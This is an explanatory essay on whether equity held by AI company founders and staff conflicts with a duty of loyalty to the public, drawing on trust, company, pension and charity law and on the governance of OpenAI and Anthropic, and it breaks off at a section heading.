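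Some of these safeguards depend on the business they are meant to restrain. Most of the company's directors must be free of any interest that could compromise their judgement, but the board itself decides whether they are. The company's chief compliance officer also helps run the yearly training for directors who sit on both boards.

Critics had urged the officials to refuse. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit since at least November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had already petitioned against OpenAI, whose *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the coalition of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. After the deal, Public Citizen's Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia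 Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The new powers answer part of this complaint only if the nonprofit's directors are willing to use them.

### Did the public consent?

There is a reasonable case that it did. Jennings legally represented OpenAI's beneficiaries, had expert advice and could have gone to court. She and Bonta also got better terms than OpenAI first offered, which most beneficiaries could not have done themselves.

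But Bonta promised only not to object, on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information and that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. He also "expressly reserves all rights and waives none." The agreement did not settle everything, and his office sued OpenAI a year later.

Consent in trust law must also cover the particular profit. Neither Bonta's agreement nor Jennings's announcement states what any director or employee stood to gain, or permits anyone to keep it. Both officials were concerned with whether the nonprofit got a fair deal, but Boardman had to give up his profit even though the trust in his case got a very good deal.

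Bonta also had other people to think about. The agreement begins with OpenAI's contribution to California's jobs and tax revenue, and OpenAI's first undertaking is to keep both headquarters in the state. An official elected by Californians would naturally want these things. But if the grandson's guardian, while negotiating with the neighbour, also got her to promise jobs for the guardian's own town, a trust lawyer would ask whose interests the guardian was representing.

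The officials' decisions are therefore best understood as a conditional choice not to challenge one restructuring. They protect the new structure from the two people most able to challenge it, but they do not authorise what its directors and staff earn afterwards.

### Company law

American courts once treated company directors like trustees, and a company could undo any contract it made with one of them. The courts gradually replaced this rule with disclosure, approval by colleagues who had no stake in the deal, and a requirement of fairness. Langbein regards this as a successful experiment that trust law should learn from.

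Section 144 of Delaware's company statute sets out these steps. Until 2025, they mainly stopped a contract from being invalid just because a director had an interest in it, but judges could still examine whether the contract was fair. Judges were especially strict with controlling stockholders. In a 1983 case about a parent company buying out a subsidiary's other owners, the Delaware Supreme Court wrote, "There is no 'safe harbor' for such divided loyalties in Delaware."

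The legislature has since created one. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2025), an interested director is safe from damages, and from a court order undoing the deal because of the conflict, if any one of these conditions is met:

- The director discloses the important facts, and a majority of the disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve it.
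- A majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders, who know the facts and are under no pressure, are in favour.
- The deal is fair to the company and its stockholders.

Controlling stockholders now get similar protection. Judges used to defer to a decision only if both an independent committee and the other stockholders had approved it. Either approval is now enough, unless the controlling stockholder is buying out the others.

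A stockholder in the power company Clearway Energy challenged the new law after Clearway's majority owner sold the company an asset linked to an Idaho wind project. The stockholder said that the price, which rose from $107 million to $117 million, was too high. A committee had approved the purchase, but the other stockholders had not voted on it. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law, even for deals made before it passed. The court ruled only on whether the law was constitutional, not on whether Clearway had overpaid.

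Boards still have to follow the steps properly. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* describes an August 2026 case, *Dodiya v. Franklin*, about the sale of the food company Whole Earth Brands. Its chief executive had allegedly sent his father's investment firm a confidential analysis valuing the shares at $9.73, when they were trading at $3.84. His father's side then built a 19.8% stake and bought the rest of the company for $4.875 a share. The board knew about the leak but later gave the chief executive confidential papers about the sale. The judge refused to apply the safe harbour at that early stage, because the board had been recklessly indifferent to another leak and had apparently misled stockholders before they voted.

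The same decision shows that the law defines "disinterested" generously. The judge accepted one director as disinterested despite a past executive relationship with the company's executive chairman. That relationship had ended in 2014 and involved over $12 million in pay. Directors of a listed company are strongly presumed to be disinterested once the board has found them independent under stock exchange rules. Anthropic's directors can now benefit from that presumption.

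Section 144 would work quite well for a chip contract with a director's own firm, because the other directors could compare prices. It is much less useful for the hypothetical chief executive who releases a model three months early. She is not contracting with herself, and a benefit that goes to stockholders generally is not a "material interest" under the statute. If every stockholder gains from the early release, company law treats her interests as aligned with theirs, but from the public's point of view that shared gain is what creates the conflict.

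The amended law also treats anyone with the right to choose most of a company's directors as a controlling stockholder. The OpenAI Foundation appears to fit that definition. If the charity made a one-sided deal with OpenAI Group, the rules in section 144 would protect the Group's other investors, but they include no safeguard for the public against those investors.

### Pension law

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs most private-sector pension plans in the United States, lists forbidden transactions. A plan may not lend money to its employer, for example, or buy services from a firm that already serves it. The people who run the plan may not use its assets for themselves. A separate list exempts useful arrangements, and the Labor Department can grant more exemptions. A plan may hire a firm to keep its records, for example, if the service is necessary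 and the price is reasonable.

In *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer relying on an exemption has to plead and prove that it applies. Current and former Cornell employees said that their retirement plans had paid the financial firms TIAA and Fidelity too much for record-keeping. A lower court had dismissed this claim because the employees had not alleged facts showing that the exemption did not apply. The Supreme Court ruled that employees need only allege a transaction on the forbidden list.

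This makes sense because the employer knows why it chose a firm and what it paid. It also makes lawsuits easier to start. Nearly every plan hires outside firms, and Justice Samuel Alito warned in a separate opinion that weak claims could now survive long enough to force expensive settlements. The Court suggested that judges could ask plaintiffs for more detail early in the case.

ERISA permits some conflicts that trust law would not, because it lets a company's own managers run its pension plan. In 1981, managers at the aircraft maker Grumman used the plan's money to buy Grumman shares while another company was trying to take Grumman over. A federal appeals court accepted that such managers may make a decision that happens to help their employer, but only after a careful and impartial investigation and "with an eye single" to the employees' interests. The court thought the Grumman managers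 had probably failed that test. They had good reason to fear for their jobs, and could have taken independent advice or stepped aside.

### Charity tax law

Federal tax law is stricter with private foundations than with public charities. A private foundation usually gets its money from one family or company, while a public charity typically relies on broader support. The law forbids almost any sale, lease or loan between a private foundation and its insiders, even at a price that favours the foundation. Insiders may charge for personal services the foundation needs, if the pay is reasonable. A public charity may deal with its insiders as long as they receive no more than the fair value of what they provide.

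Suppose a founder leases a data centre to her charity for $6 million a year, when a fair rent would be $10 million. If the charity is a private foundation, she owes a penalty tax of 10% of the fair rent, or $1 million, for the first year, even though the foundation saves $4 million. A public charity could accept the same lease without any penalty.

If she charged a public charity $13 million, she would have to return the extra $3 million with interest and pay a 25% tax ($750,000) on the excess. If she refused to return the money, she would owe a further tax of $6 million. These penalties come closer to deterring overcharging than repayment alone.

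Congress banned self-dealing by private foundations in 1969 because a fairness test had been too hard to enforce. This counts against Langbein's argument that the strict rule belongs to the age of Lord Eldon, because American courts had modern procedures by 1969 and legislators still preferred a ban where few outsiders were watching.

OpenAI's nonprofit obtained its tax exemption as a public charity, so the looser test applies to its dealings with insiders while it keeps that status. The test can also cover benefits an insider receives through a company the charity controls. However, the test is whether the insider was overpaid, and someone can be paid fairly and still rush a release to protect the value of her shares.

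The table shows how each system would treat the neighbour's $50,000 loan to her café if she charged it a fair rate of interest.

| Her position | Could the loan stand? |
|---|---|
| Trustee | Only with authorisation, if the beneficiary objects |
| Company director | Yes, with disclosure and disinterested approval, or if she proves it was fair |
| Manager of a pension plan | No, unless the Labor Department exempts it |
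| Manager of a private foundation | No |
| Director of a public charity | Yes, without a tax penalty |

### Does choosing the PBC form authorise the profit?

An AI company could argue that it has had permission from the start, because it chose to be a public benefit corporation under a Delaware statute and its investors bought shares on those terms. Section 365(c) of the Delaware Code also provides that a director's shareholding does not by itself create a conflict when she balances the different interests, unless it would create one in an ordinary company.

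Investors who buy shares in a public benefit corporation accept that its directors may give up some profit for the public's sake, but their consent does not mean the public has agreed to bear some risk for them. Latsonas imagines a friend who cycles the length of Japan to save a library and has also promised her backers a profit. The backers have agreed to share the money with the library, but nobody has asked the library's readers whether they accept the split.

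The company's better argument is that it doesn't need the public's permission. Delaware's statute gives the intended recipients of the public benefit no claim against the directors, and without a duty there is no conflicted profit to authorise. For a company that has made no other binding promise, this is probably legally correct. But the argument depends on the public not being a beneficiary, so a company that relies on it can hardly also call itself humanity's trustee.

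Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) also have wide discretion over how they balance competing interests and how they report on that balance. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that this discretion means the form could slip into "greenwashing completely". His criticism is harder to dismiss because Patagonia is itself a well-regarded PBC.

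Anthropic can use the argument more easily than OpenAI can. It has been a PBC since its founding in 2021, so anyone who relied on its stated purpose could have known that investors' interests would count too. OpenAI began as a charity, and making its new company a PBC cannot release the nonprofit from its founding promise, just as the neighbour could not escape her duties to the grandson by turning her café into a company.

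## Whether staff and founder equity breaches loyalty

Choosing the public benefit form may answer investors' complaints, but it leaves a moral objection to the people inside the company. They help decide how to develop and release AI, and many of them own shares that rise when it sells. Step by step, the objection is:

1. Staff exercise part of the steward's control over advanced AI.
2. Equity gives them a personal stake in the commercial value of that AI.
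3. That stake conflicts, or may conflict, with the steward's duty to humanity.
4. Nobody entitled to authorise the stake has done so.
5. Therefore staff who hold equity breach the duty of loyalty.

The argument depends on two assumptions, that the company owes humanity a duty and that its staff share that duty. No court has accepted either, so for now the conclusion is a moral claim, though trust law offers a way to test it.

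The equity stakes are large. Latsonas reports that Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI Group, while current and former employees and other investors hold 47%. In May 2025 Altman told employees that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares. At the November offering price of $83, each founder's shares were worth nearly $20 billion.

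### Who controls the AI

The first premise is plainly true of founders who run the company and of executives who can approve or stop a release. Those who sit on the board already owe fiduciary duties, but they owe them to the company and its stockholders.

A researcher who tests a model for dangerous abilities has less power, but still some. She chooses what to try, decides when the model has been tested enough, and writes the summary that executives read instead of the raw results. She is like a surveyor who values a house for a trustee. The surveyor can't sell the house, and trust law doesn't treat him as a trustee, but the trustee would be making a mistake to rely on him if he had a secret interest in the sale. If the researcher's shares are a problem, they are mainly a problem for the company that relies on her.

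A recruiter or payroll clerk at the same company doesn't control any decisions covered by the no-conflict and no-profit rules, so her shares make her only an investor.

American government ethics rules make a similar distinction. Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids federal employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects their own finances. The regulations exempt small holdings, including up to $15,000 of a listed company's shares in many cases. An official may therefore own shares in a drug company, but she can't help decide whether to approve its drug if she owns a lot of them. On this model, the first premise should cover only staff who take part in a particular decision, which would exclude most of the workforce.

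The obvious reply is that employees who have no power individually can have a great deal together. OpenAI's employees showed this in November 2023.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, and its chief technology officer said it would match their pay. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

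Altman's dismissal also put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, outside investors were then pulling out of such purchases and considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero. After Altman returned, the sale closed in February 2024 at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

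The chapter calls employees and suppliers with large equity stakes "superstakeholders". Like other shareholders, they want the share price to rise, but they can also cripple the company by withholding labour or computing power. OpenAI had designed its structure to keep shareholders from pushing the company towards profit. According to the chapter, OpenAI then gave the same motive to people who had more leverage than ordinary shareholders. The chapter acknowledges that its account of what drove the staff is speculative.

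On *The TED AI Show* in 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, gave several reasons why employees supported his return. She said some stood to make a lot of money from the share sale, but others loved their team or didn't want to lose their jobs. They had also heard that the company would collapse unless Altman returned, and some were afraid to oppose him. The board had told them very little about its reasons for dismissing him. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return. Altman had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI.

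The signatures can't show which explanation is right. If money was the main motive, people with many shares should have signed more often than people with few, but more than nine in ten signed, which leaves hardly any difference to measure. The share sale probably made signing easier for many people who had other reasons to sign.

Trust law would not need to settle the motive behind the employees' letter threatening to resign, because the no-conflict rule applies to honest people too. But the letter is a poor example of disloyalty, because an employee who threatens to resign is using her own freedom to leave, not a power that anyone entrusted to her. A trust's bookkeeper may also quit when the trustees do something he dislikes. The letter is better evidence that a board whose members hold no shares may be unable to carry out a decision that hurts employees who do.

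### What a delay costs

Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year and owns $10 million of her company's shares. She thinks a new model needs three more months of tests, and she expects the share price to fall 15% if the company waits. Persuading the company to wait would cost her $1.5 million, nearly four years' salary. A colleague on the same salary without shares would lose nothing, unless the delay led to job cuts.

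Her expected loss also depends on her influence. If her report has a one-in-ten chance of changing the decision, writing it costs her $150,000 on average. A junior employee with $200,000 in shares and a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing anything would lose $30 on average. An Anthropic founder who could decide alone would lose about $3 billion. The conflict therefore grows with the size of the holding and the power to affect its value, and people at the top of a company tend to have the most of both.

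The fall may be temporary. If the price recovers when the model comes out, a researcher who wasn't going to sell that year has lost nothing. She may also care less than the figures suggest, because $8.5 million is still a fortune. But rich people often still want more money, for status, for control, or to give away, and trust law has never excused a conflicted trustee for being too wealthy to be tempted.

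Equity gives staff some reason to be careful, as its defenders can argue, because a serious accident would hurt their shares too. Suppose that skipping the tests adds a 1% chance of an accident that halves the share price. The researcher would lose $50,000 on average by skipping them, compared with $1.5 million by waiting. Skipping the tests would have to add a 30% chance of such an accident before her shares gave her a reason to wait. Injuries from the accident affect this calculation only to the extent that they lower the share price, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

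Options make the imbalance worse. An option to buy a share for $80 is worth $20 to someone who uses it when the price is $100. If a delay cuts the price to $85, the option is worth $5, so a 15% fall in the share price removes three-quarters of the option's value. The option is worth nothing once the price falls to $80. Someone paid in options therefore has a lot to lose from a modest delay, but would lose no more from a catastrophe that cuts the price to $10 than from a bad quarter that cuts it to $80.

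### Does the money affect judgement?

The third premise requires only that a conflict be possible, and the arithmetic shows that it is. There is some empirical evidence on how much conflicts change people's actual decisions.

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Students worked in pairs, one playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same documents, predicted what the judge had awarded, and then tried to settle. They earned a bonus for an accurate prediction, which gave them a financial reason to be objective.

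In one experiment with 94 pairs, half the pairs learned their roles before reading the documents and half afterwards. Among pairs who knew their roles first, the motorcyclists' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% failed to settle. Among the others, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. The participants seem to have become biased mostly while reading. This suggests that owning shares in an AI company can bias researchers when they read ambiguous test results, well before the vote on a release.

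The participants were students with small sums at stake, and playing one side of a lawsuit encourages partisanship in a way that owning shares may not. Still, the experiments show that people can distort evidence in their own favour without meaning to. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, described something similar in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), calling Silicon Valley a bubble whose members sincerely believe that their work benefits everyone. If she is right, their sincerity does little to protect against this bias.

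Disclosure may not help either. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore ran an experiment with just under 150 students. Estimators guessed the value of jars of coins after seeing each jar briefly from a distance. Advisers could study the jars closely and suggest a figure to them. Advisers paid for the estimator's accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimator guessed high suggested about $20 if the estimator didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if the estimator knew.

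The researchers suggested that an adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel free to exaggerate, and may exaggerate more to make up for the discount she expects. The estimators did discount the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were worse than without disclosure.

Later findings are more encouraging. For *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014) ran three experiments in which advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Disclosure then helped, because many advisers turned the conflict down so as to have nothing to disclose. An Anthropic founder can't easily do that, and still holds the 240 million shares after the prospectus discloses them.

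The closest evidence from business concerns product recalls. In *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak (2015) studied several hundred large American companies whose products the Food and Drug Administration regulates. Companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in stock options were more likely to have recalls, and had more of them. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives, perhaps because they were more personally invested in the company. The study was not an experiment, so the options may not have caused the recalls. Boards that want to take risks may hire bold executives and also pay them in options. A recall can also be the responsible choice when a product is faulty.

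Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of AI company staff. Researchers could usefully give employees with different shareholdings the same anonymised test results and ask them whether the model was ready for release. The evidence so far supports a general worry about financial stakes, but it doesn't show how many releases they have changed.

### Staff who put their shares at risk

Some employees have acted against their financial interest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. He believed refusing would cost him his vested equity, which he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms that May in *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't* (2024). Altman then said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company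 released former employees from the agreements.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked companies not to punish criticism by interfering with staff's vested financial benefits. Latsonas notes that former OpenAI employees also filed a brief in Musk's case, urging the court to take the original nonprofit's constraints seriously.

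These people show that equity doesn't determine what its owners do, but their example doesn't rule out an effect, because the public rarely hears from those who signed the exit agreements and kept quiet. The agreements also point to a danger that has little to do with the share price. If a company can cancel or freeze someone's shares, it can use them to pressure her even after she leaves, which it can't do with salary it has already paid.

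### Reasonable pay and *Re Macadam*

In English law, trustees can be paid only if someone has agreed to it. This limits the natural defence on the fourth premise, which is that equity is just pay and trustees get paid. The High Court of Justice's *Pullan v Wilson & Ors* (2014) quotes a leading textbook's explanation that a trustee who could charge for his services would have an interest opposed to his duty to make sure that nobody overcharges the trust. Besides the usual ways of authorising a profit, the Trustee Act 2000 lets a professional trustee's fellow trustees agree in writing to pay him a reasonable amount, unless the trust is charitable.

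A court can check whether such a fee is reasonable. The trustee in *Pullan* was an accountant who had charged several family trusts £400 an hour for his own time. A jointly appointed expert thought £275 would have been fair. Experts could likewise compare a researcher's shares with what rival companies offer, and might conclude that $10 million was the going rate. That would answer a complaint that the company had overpaid her, but not a complaint that her pay depends on what she says about the tests.

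Doing real work for the money is not a complete defence either. In *Re Macadam* (1946), two trustees had the power to appoint a company's directors and appointed themselves. The court ordered them to hand over their directors' fees to the trust. *The Theoretical Basis of the Trustee's Duty of Loyalty*, by McClean, quotes Mr Justice Cohen's view that "the root of the matter" was whether the trustee got the paid post "by virtue of his position as trustee".

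That test would catch a salary as easily as shares, since a director's fee is a kind of salary. The deciding fact in Macadam was that the trustees had used their power to appoint themselves as directors. An engineer who accepts a job offer that includes shares has not used the steward's power to get them. Founders who control a company and award themselves new shares would look much more like the Macadam trustees.

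It can also matter whether the post or the pay came before the fiduciary role. In *Kathryn Mary Clevely & Anor v Janet Mary Atkinson & Ors* (High Court of Justice, 2022), a man had run a family company as a director before he became executor of his mother's estate, which owned nearly all the shares. The judge accepted that an executor must normally account for pay from a post he got through the estate's shares. She thought this would not apply to a directorship he held, or pay he had agreed, before he became executor.

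Anthropic's founders might defend their original shares by saying that they owned them before the Long-Term Benefit Trust existed. But Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it began, so they took on its public purpose and its shares at about the same time. The defence is weaker at OpenAI. Staff there first worked for a charity whose certificate ruled out private gain, and then, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes, moved to a for-profit company and received equity. An engineer could say that she merely accepted the new terms, but anyone who both arranged the move and gained from it would have more to justify.

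Under the no-conflict rule, a fixed salary looks different from a share of the takings. In *Williams v Barton* (1927), a trustee worked for a firm of stockbrokers that paid him half the commission on any business he brought in. He persuaded his fellow trustee to have the firm value the trust's investments. He took no part in the valuation and didn't set the fee, but he still had to give up his commission. The judge said the trust was entitled to his "unfettered advice" on which brokers to use, and that his commission gave him a reason to recommend his own firm.

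*Guinness v Saunders* (1990), which the judge in *Clevely* also discussed, concerned a much larger sum. Guinness paid one of its directors, Mr Ward, £5.2 million for helping it take over another company. His fee was a percentage of the value of the bid, so he would earn more if Guinness paid more. A committee of Mr Ward and two other directors had approved the fee, but the company's rules allowed only the full board to do so. The House of Lords made him return all of it and refused him an allowance for his work.

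Equity is more like Ward's fee and Barton's commission than a salary, because all three vary with the decision the adviser is advising on. Barton's commission rose when the trust used his firm, and the researcher's shares rise in value when the company releases on time.

If a court ordered staff to give up their shares, they might receive an equitable allowance. The High Court of Justice's *Vanida Walker v Ekkachai Somboonsarn* (2025) summarises the present approach. Allowances are exceptional, and courts won't grant one that would encourage fiduciaries to break their duties. Courts ultimately ask whether it would be unfair for the beneficiaries to take the profit without paying for the skill, labour and risk that produced it. An honest researcher with rare skills would have a good claim to the value of her work, but not to the current value of her shares.

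The company can't make staff and founder equity permissible simply by voting to allow it. The directors of an English charity tried something similar in *In re The French Protestant Hospital* (1951). Their royal charter let them change the byelaws, and they wanted to do so to let the charity pay their own professional firms. The court held that they were in the same position as trustees, who may not take payment for their services. American charities can pay insiders reasonable amounts, so an American court might have been more lenient. Even so, a board's approval of share ownership carries little weight when all its members own shares.

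### What section 365(c) permits

Delaware's legislature has partly answered the fourth premise for directors. Under section 365(c), in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, owning the company's stock "shall not alone" give a director a conflict of interest when she balances profit against the public benefit. The section makes an exception for holdings that would create a conflict in an ordinary company. That exception might cover a special class of shares that would receive all the money from a sale while ordinary shareholders got nothing.

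Section 365(b) protects a balancing decision only if it is disinterested, and without subsection (c) a plaintiff could argue that no founder with $20 billion in shares is disinterested about a delay. Under subsection (c), such a founder can vote against the delay and will probably still count as disinterested. If she has no other conflict, failing to balance properly is not a breach of loyalty either, unless the company's certificate provides otherwise.

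Few people could sue over balancing. Only stockholders can, and in a listed company they must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 Anthropic shares. Many investors could meet that threshold, but they gain from a higher share price just as the founder does.

Section 365(c) applies "for the purposes of this section", so it settles whether a director has breached Delaware's balancing duty, not whether she would be disloyal as a trustee. It covers only directors. Most other staff don't need it, because they owe their legal duty to a company that benefits when its share price rises. It also covers only decisions that involve balancing. On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors must set stockholders' financial interests aside, so there is arguably nothing for them to balance. A director who voted against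 a safety delay while holding a large stake might therefore be unable to rely on section 365(c), though no court has considered the point.

The fourth premise therefore depends on whose permission counts. Delaware law permits directors to own shares, but only with respect to their duties to the company and its stockholders. If humanity is the beneficiary, the premise holds, because nobody has given permission on humanity's behalf.

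The conclusion that owning equity is itself a breach of loyalty goes too far. A trustee who owns shares in a building firm does nothing disloyal until the trust considers hiring that firm. Similarly, a person with a large stake in an AI company would breach loyalty by helping to decide on a release. A payroll clerk with equity is therefore not in breach, and a researcher who runs tests is a borderline case. The distinction makes no practical difference for a chief executive, because deciding on releases is her job.

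### Paying people differently

If the problem is that people make decisions while holding shares, a company can change either how they are paid or who decides. The table shows how much the researcher with $10 million in shares would lose from a 15% fall in the share price under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Her loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | $1.5 million |
| Equivalent pay in cash | Nothing |
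| Shares she can't sell for five years | $1.5 million, if the price stays down |
| Gains capped at $20 million | $1.5 million |
| Blind trust that still holds the shares | $1.5 million |
| Blind trust that has sold them | Nothing |
| Irrevocable gift of 80% to charity | $300,000 |

Paying in cash instead of shares is the simplest fix, as long as the cash isn't a bonus tied to sales. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that salaried employees also tend to prefer a stable company to a risky one. Young companies pay in shares because they have little cash and banks won't lend to them. That reason is weaker for a company that can raise $118 billion in a month, though it may prefer to spend the money on computing. A company that stopped offering shares would also risk losing researchers to less careful rivals that still offered them. Under trust law, that risk would be a reason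 to ask for permission to offer shares, but it wouldn't excuse offering them without permission.

A long holding period for equity removes the temptation to rush a release before a share sale, but it helps less if a researcher fears that a delay will let a rival win permanently. A cap on profits works only once someone reaches it. OpenAI's early investors agreed to limit their profits to as much as a hundred times their investment, so they still had a lot to gain.

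The same chapter considers shares tied to safety. An employee would receive more of them after three years if the company met safety goals, and fewer if it had accidents. Staff would have an interest in making the safety measure easy to meet, so the chapter prefers an outside referee, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, to a board that might itself drift towards profit. An award paid after three years also can't be reduced for harm that appears in year ten, and few people would accept a job whose pay arrived that late.

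They also suggest changing how the company borrows, so that it could pay staff in cash. One kind of bond would need no repayment if the company met its social goals. Another would provide cheap debt that turned into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's holdings. Shareholders and staff would therefore lose money by pushing the company away from its mission. The main difficulty is finding lenders willing to accept such terms.

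Recusal is the usual answer to a conflict of interest in company law. For example, in the first Delaware case on public benefit directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a company needed money from two existing investors, one of which had two representatives on the company's board. The deal would raise the investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The board left the negotiations to an independent committee, and the court dismissed the claims against the committee's members.

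This works when only a few people have the conflict. If everyone has stock, as Altman put it, there may be nobody inside the company who understands the model and has no stake in it. The company could still keep a small testing team on cash pay and require executives with shares to accept its decision to delay. It could also borrow a method from the lawsuit experiments, where the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4% when students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. A researcher who wants to release a model could be required to write the best case for waiting first. This would be easy to do, but it wouldn't change the researcher's financial stake.

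Politicians use blind trusts so that they don't know which companies their decisions will enrich, but a founder who puts 240 million Anthropic shares into one knows what it holds until the trustee sells them. Selling that many shares could also lower the price and weaken the founder's control. For most researchers, a rule requiring them to sell a fixed part of their shares each quarter would serve the same purpose with less paperwork.

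### The founders' giving pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. A supporter could say that this removes most of the conflict, because founders who plan to keep only a fifth have much less to gain from a rising share price.

The founders' giving pledge doesn't bind them. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, reports that the timing, amounts and recipients are undecided. The founders may well intend to keep the pledge, but because they can revoke it, they still own all their shares for the purposes of the no-conflict rule.

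Under a binding pledge, each founder would still keep about 48 million shares, worth $4 billion at the offering price. A 15% fall in the share price would then cost each founder about $600 million instead of $3 billion, a much smaller loss but still large enough to matter to almost anyone.

The shares that the founders have pledged to give away can also affect their judgement. In October, at the last private price, the founders' shares were worth about $99 billion and the pledge nearly $80 billion. A month later, at the public offering price, the same pledge was worth $112 billion because the share price had risen. Canelakes (2026) observes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the size of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price. A founder who hopes to pay for malaria treatment with her shares has an unselfish reason to want a higher price, and might find it easier to act on than a selfish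 one. The duty of loyalty makes no exception for unselfish motives, so the neighbour may not gamble with the grandson's school money even if she intends to give her winnings to a hospital.

The same goes for Anthropic's other promises. The company has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its total, into a Public Benefit Fund. Faisal values them at roughly $74 billion soon after the offering, so a 15% fall in the share price would cost the fund about $11 billion. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts at up to three to one, so an employee who gives $1 million could direct as much as $4 million to a cause she cares about. If her gift and the match come in shares, the match also ties the cause more closely to the share price.

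To remove the conflict, the founders would have to give their shares irrevocably to charities they don't control, and the charities would have to sell them. The value of the gift would then no longer depend on Anthropic's next release. The founders have reasons to resist, since they would lose the votes attached to the shares and the ability to choose recipients later.

While the money stays in Anthropic shares, the conflict can spread to the charities. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes nonprofits preparing to expand in the hope of receiving some of it. These may include some of the groups best placed to call for a delay, and a group that has hired staff because it expects a gift has its own reason to keep quiet.

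## Structures that separate control of AI from profit

A company whose founders and staff keep their shares can still give the important decisions to people who own none. The grandson's trustee, for example, could keep her café and ask a retired teacher with no stake in it to decide whether it may borrow the boy's money. The teacher protects the boy only if she hears about a loan before the money leaves the account and the neighbour can't replace her for refusing it.

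OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and most of the directors who did so left the board within days. OpenAI and Anthropic each now have a separate body that chooses most or all of their directors. Anthropic's is a group of trustees who own none of the company, while OpenAI's is a charity that owns about a quarter of the business.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust began with less power than it has now. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company promised to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic". The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original mechanism, special Class T shares that let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

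Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to Zinner. One of those four seats requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own. Its single Class T share has no claim on profits and generally no vote on matters other than electing directors. The trustees hold no equity, and Anthropic pays them only for their service, so they lose no money if the share price falls.

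The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Nasdaq rules usually call for independent directors on that committee, but they exempt companies whose board a single holder controls, and Anthropic uses the exemption, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it does let Amodei, who has about $20 billion in shares, learn who may join the body that is supposed to be independent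 of that money.

Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, called the choice of five such people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that the founders' role in picking the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

### How the trustees could stop a release

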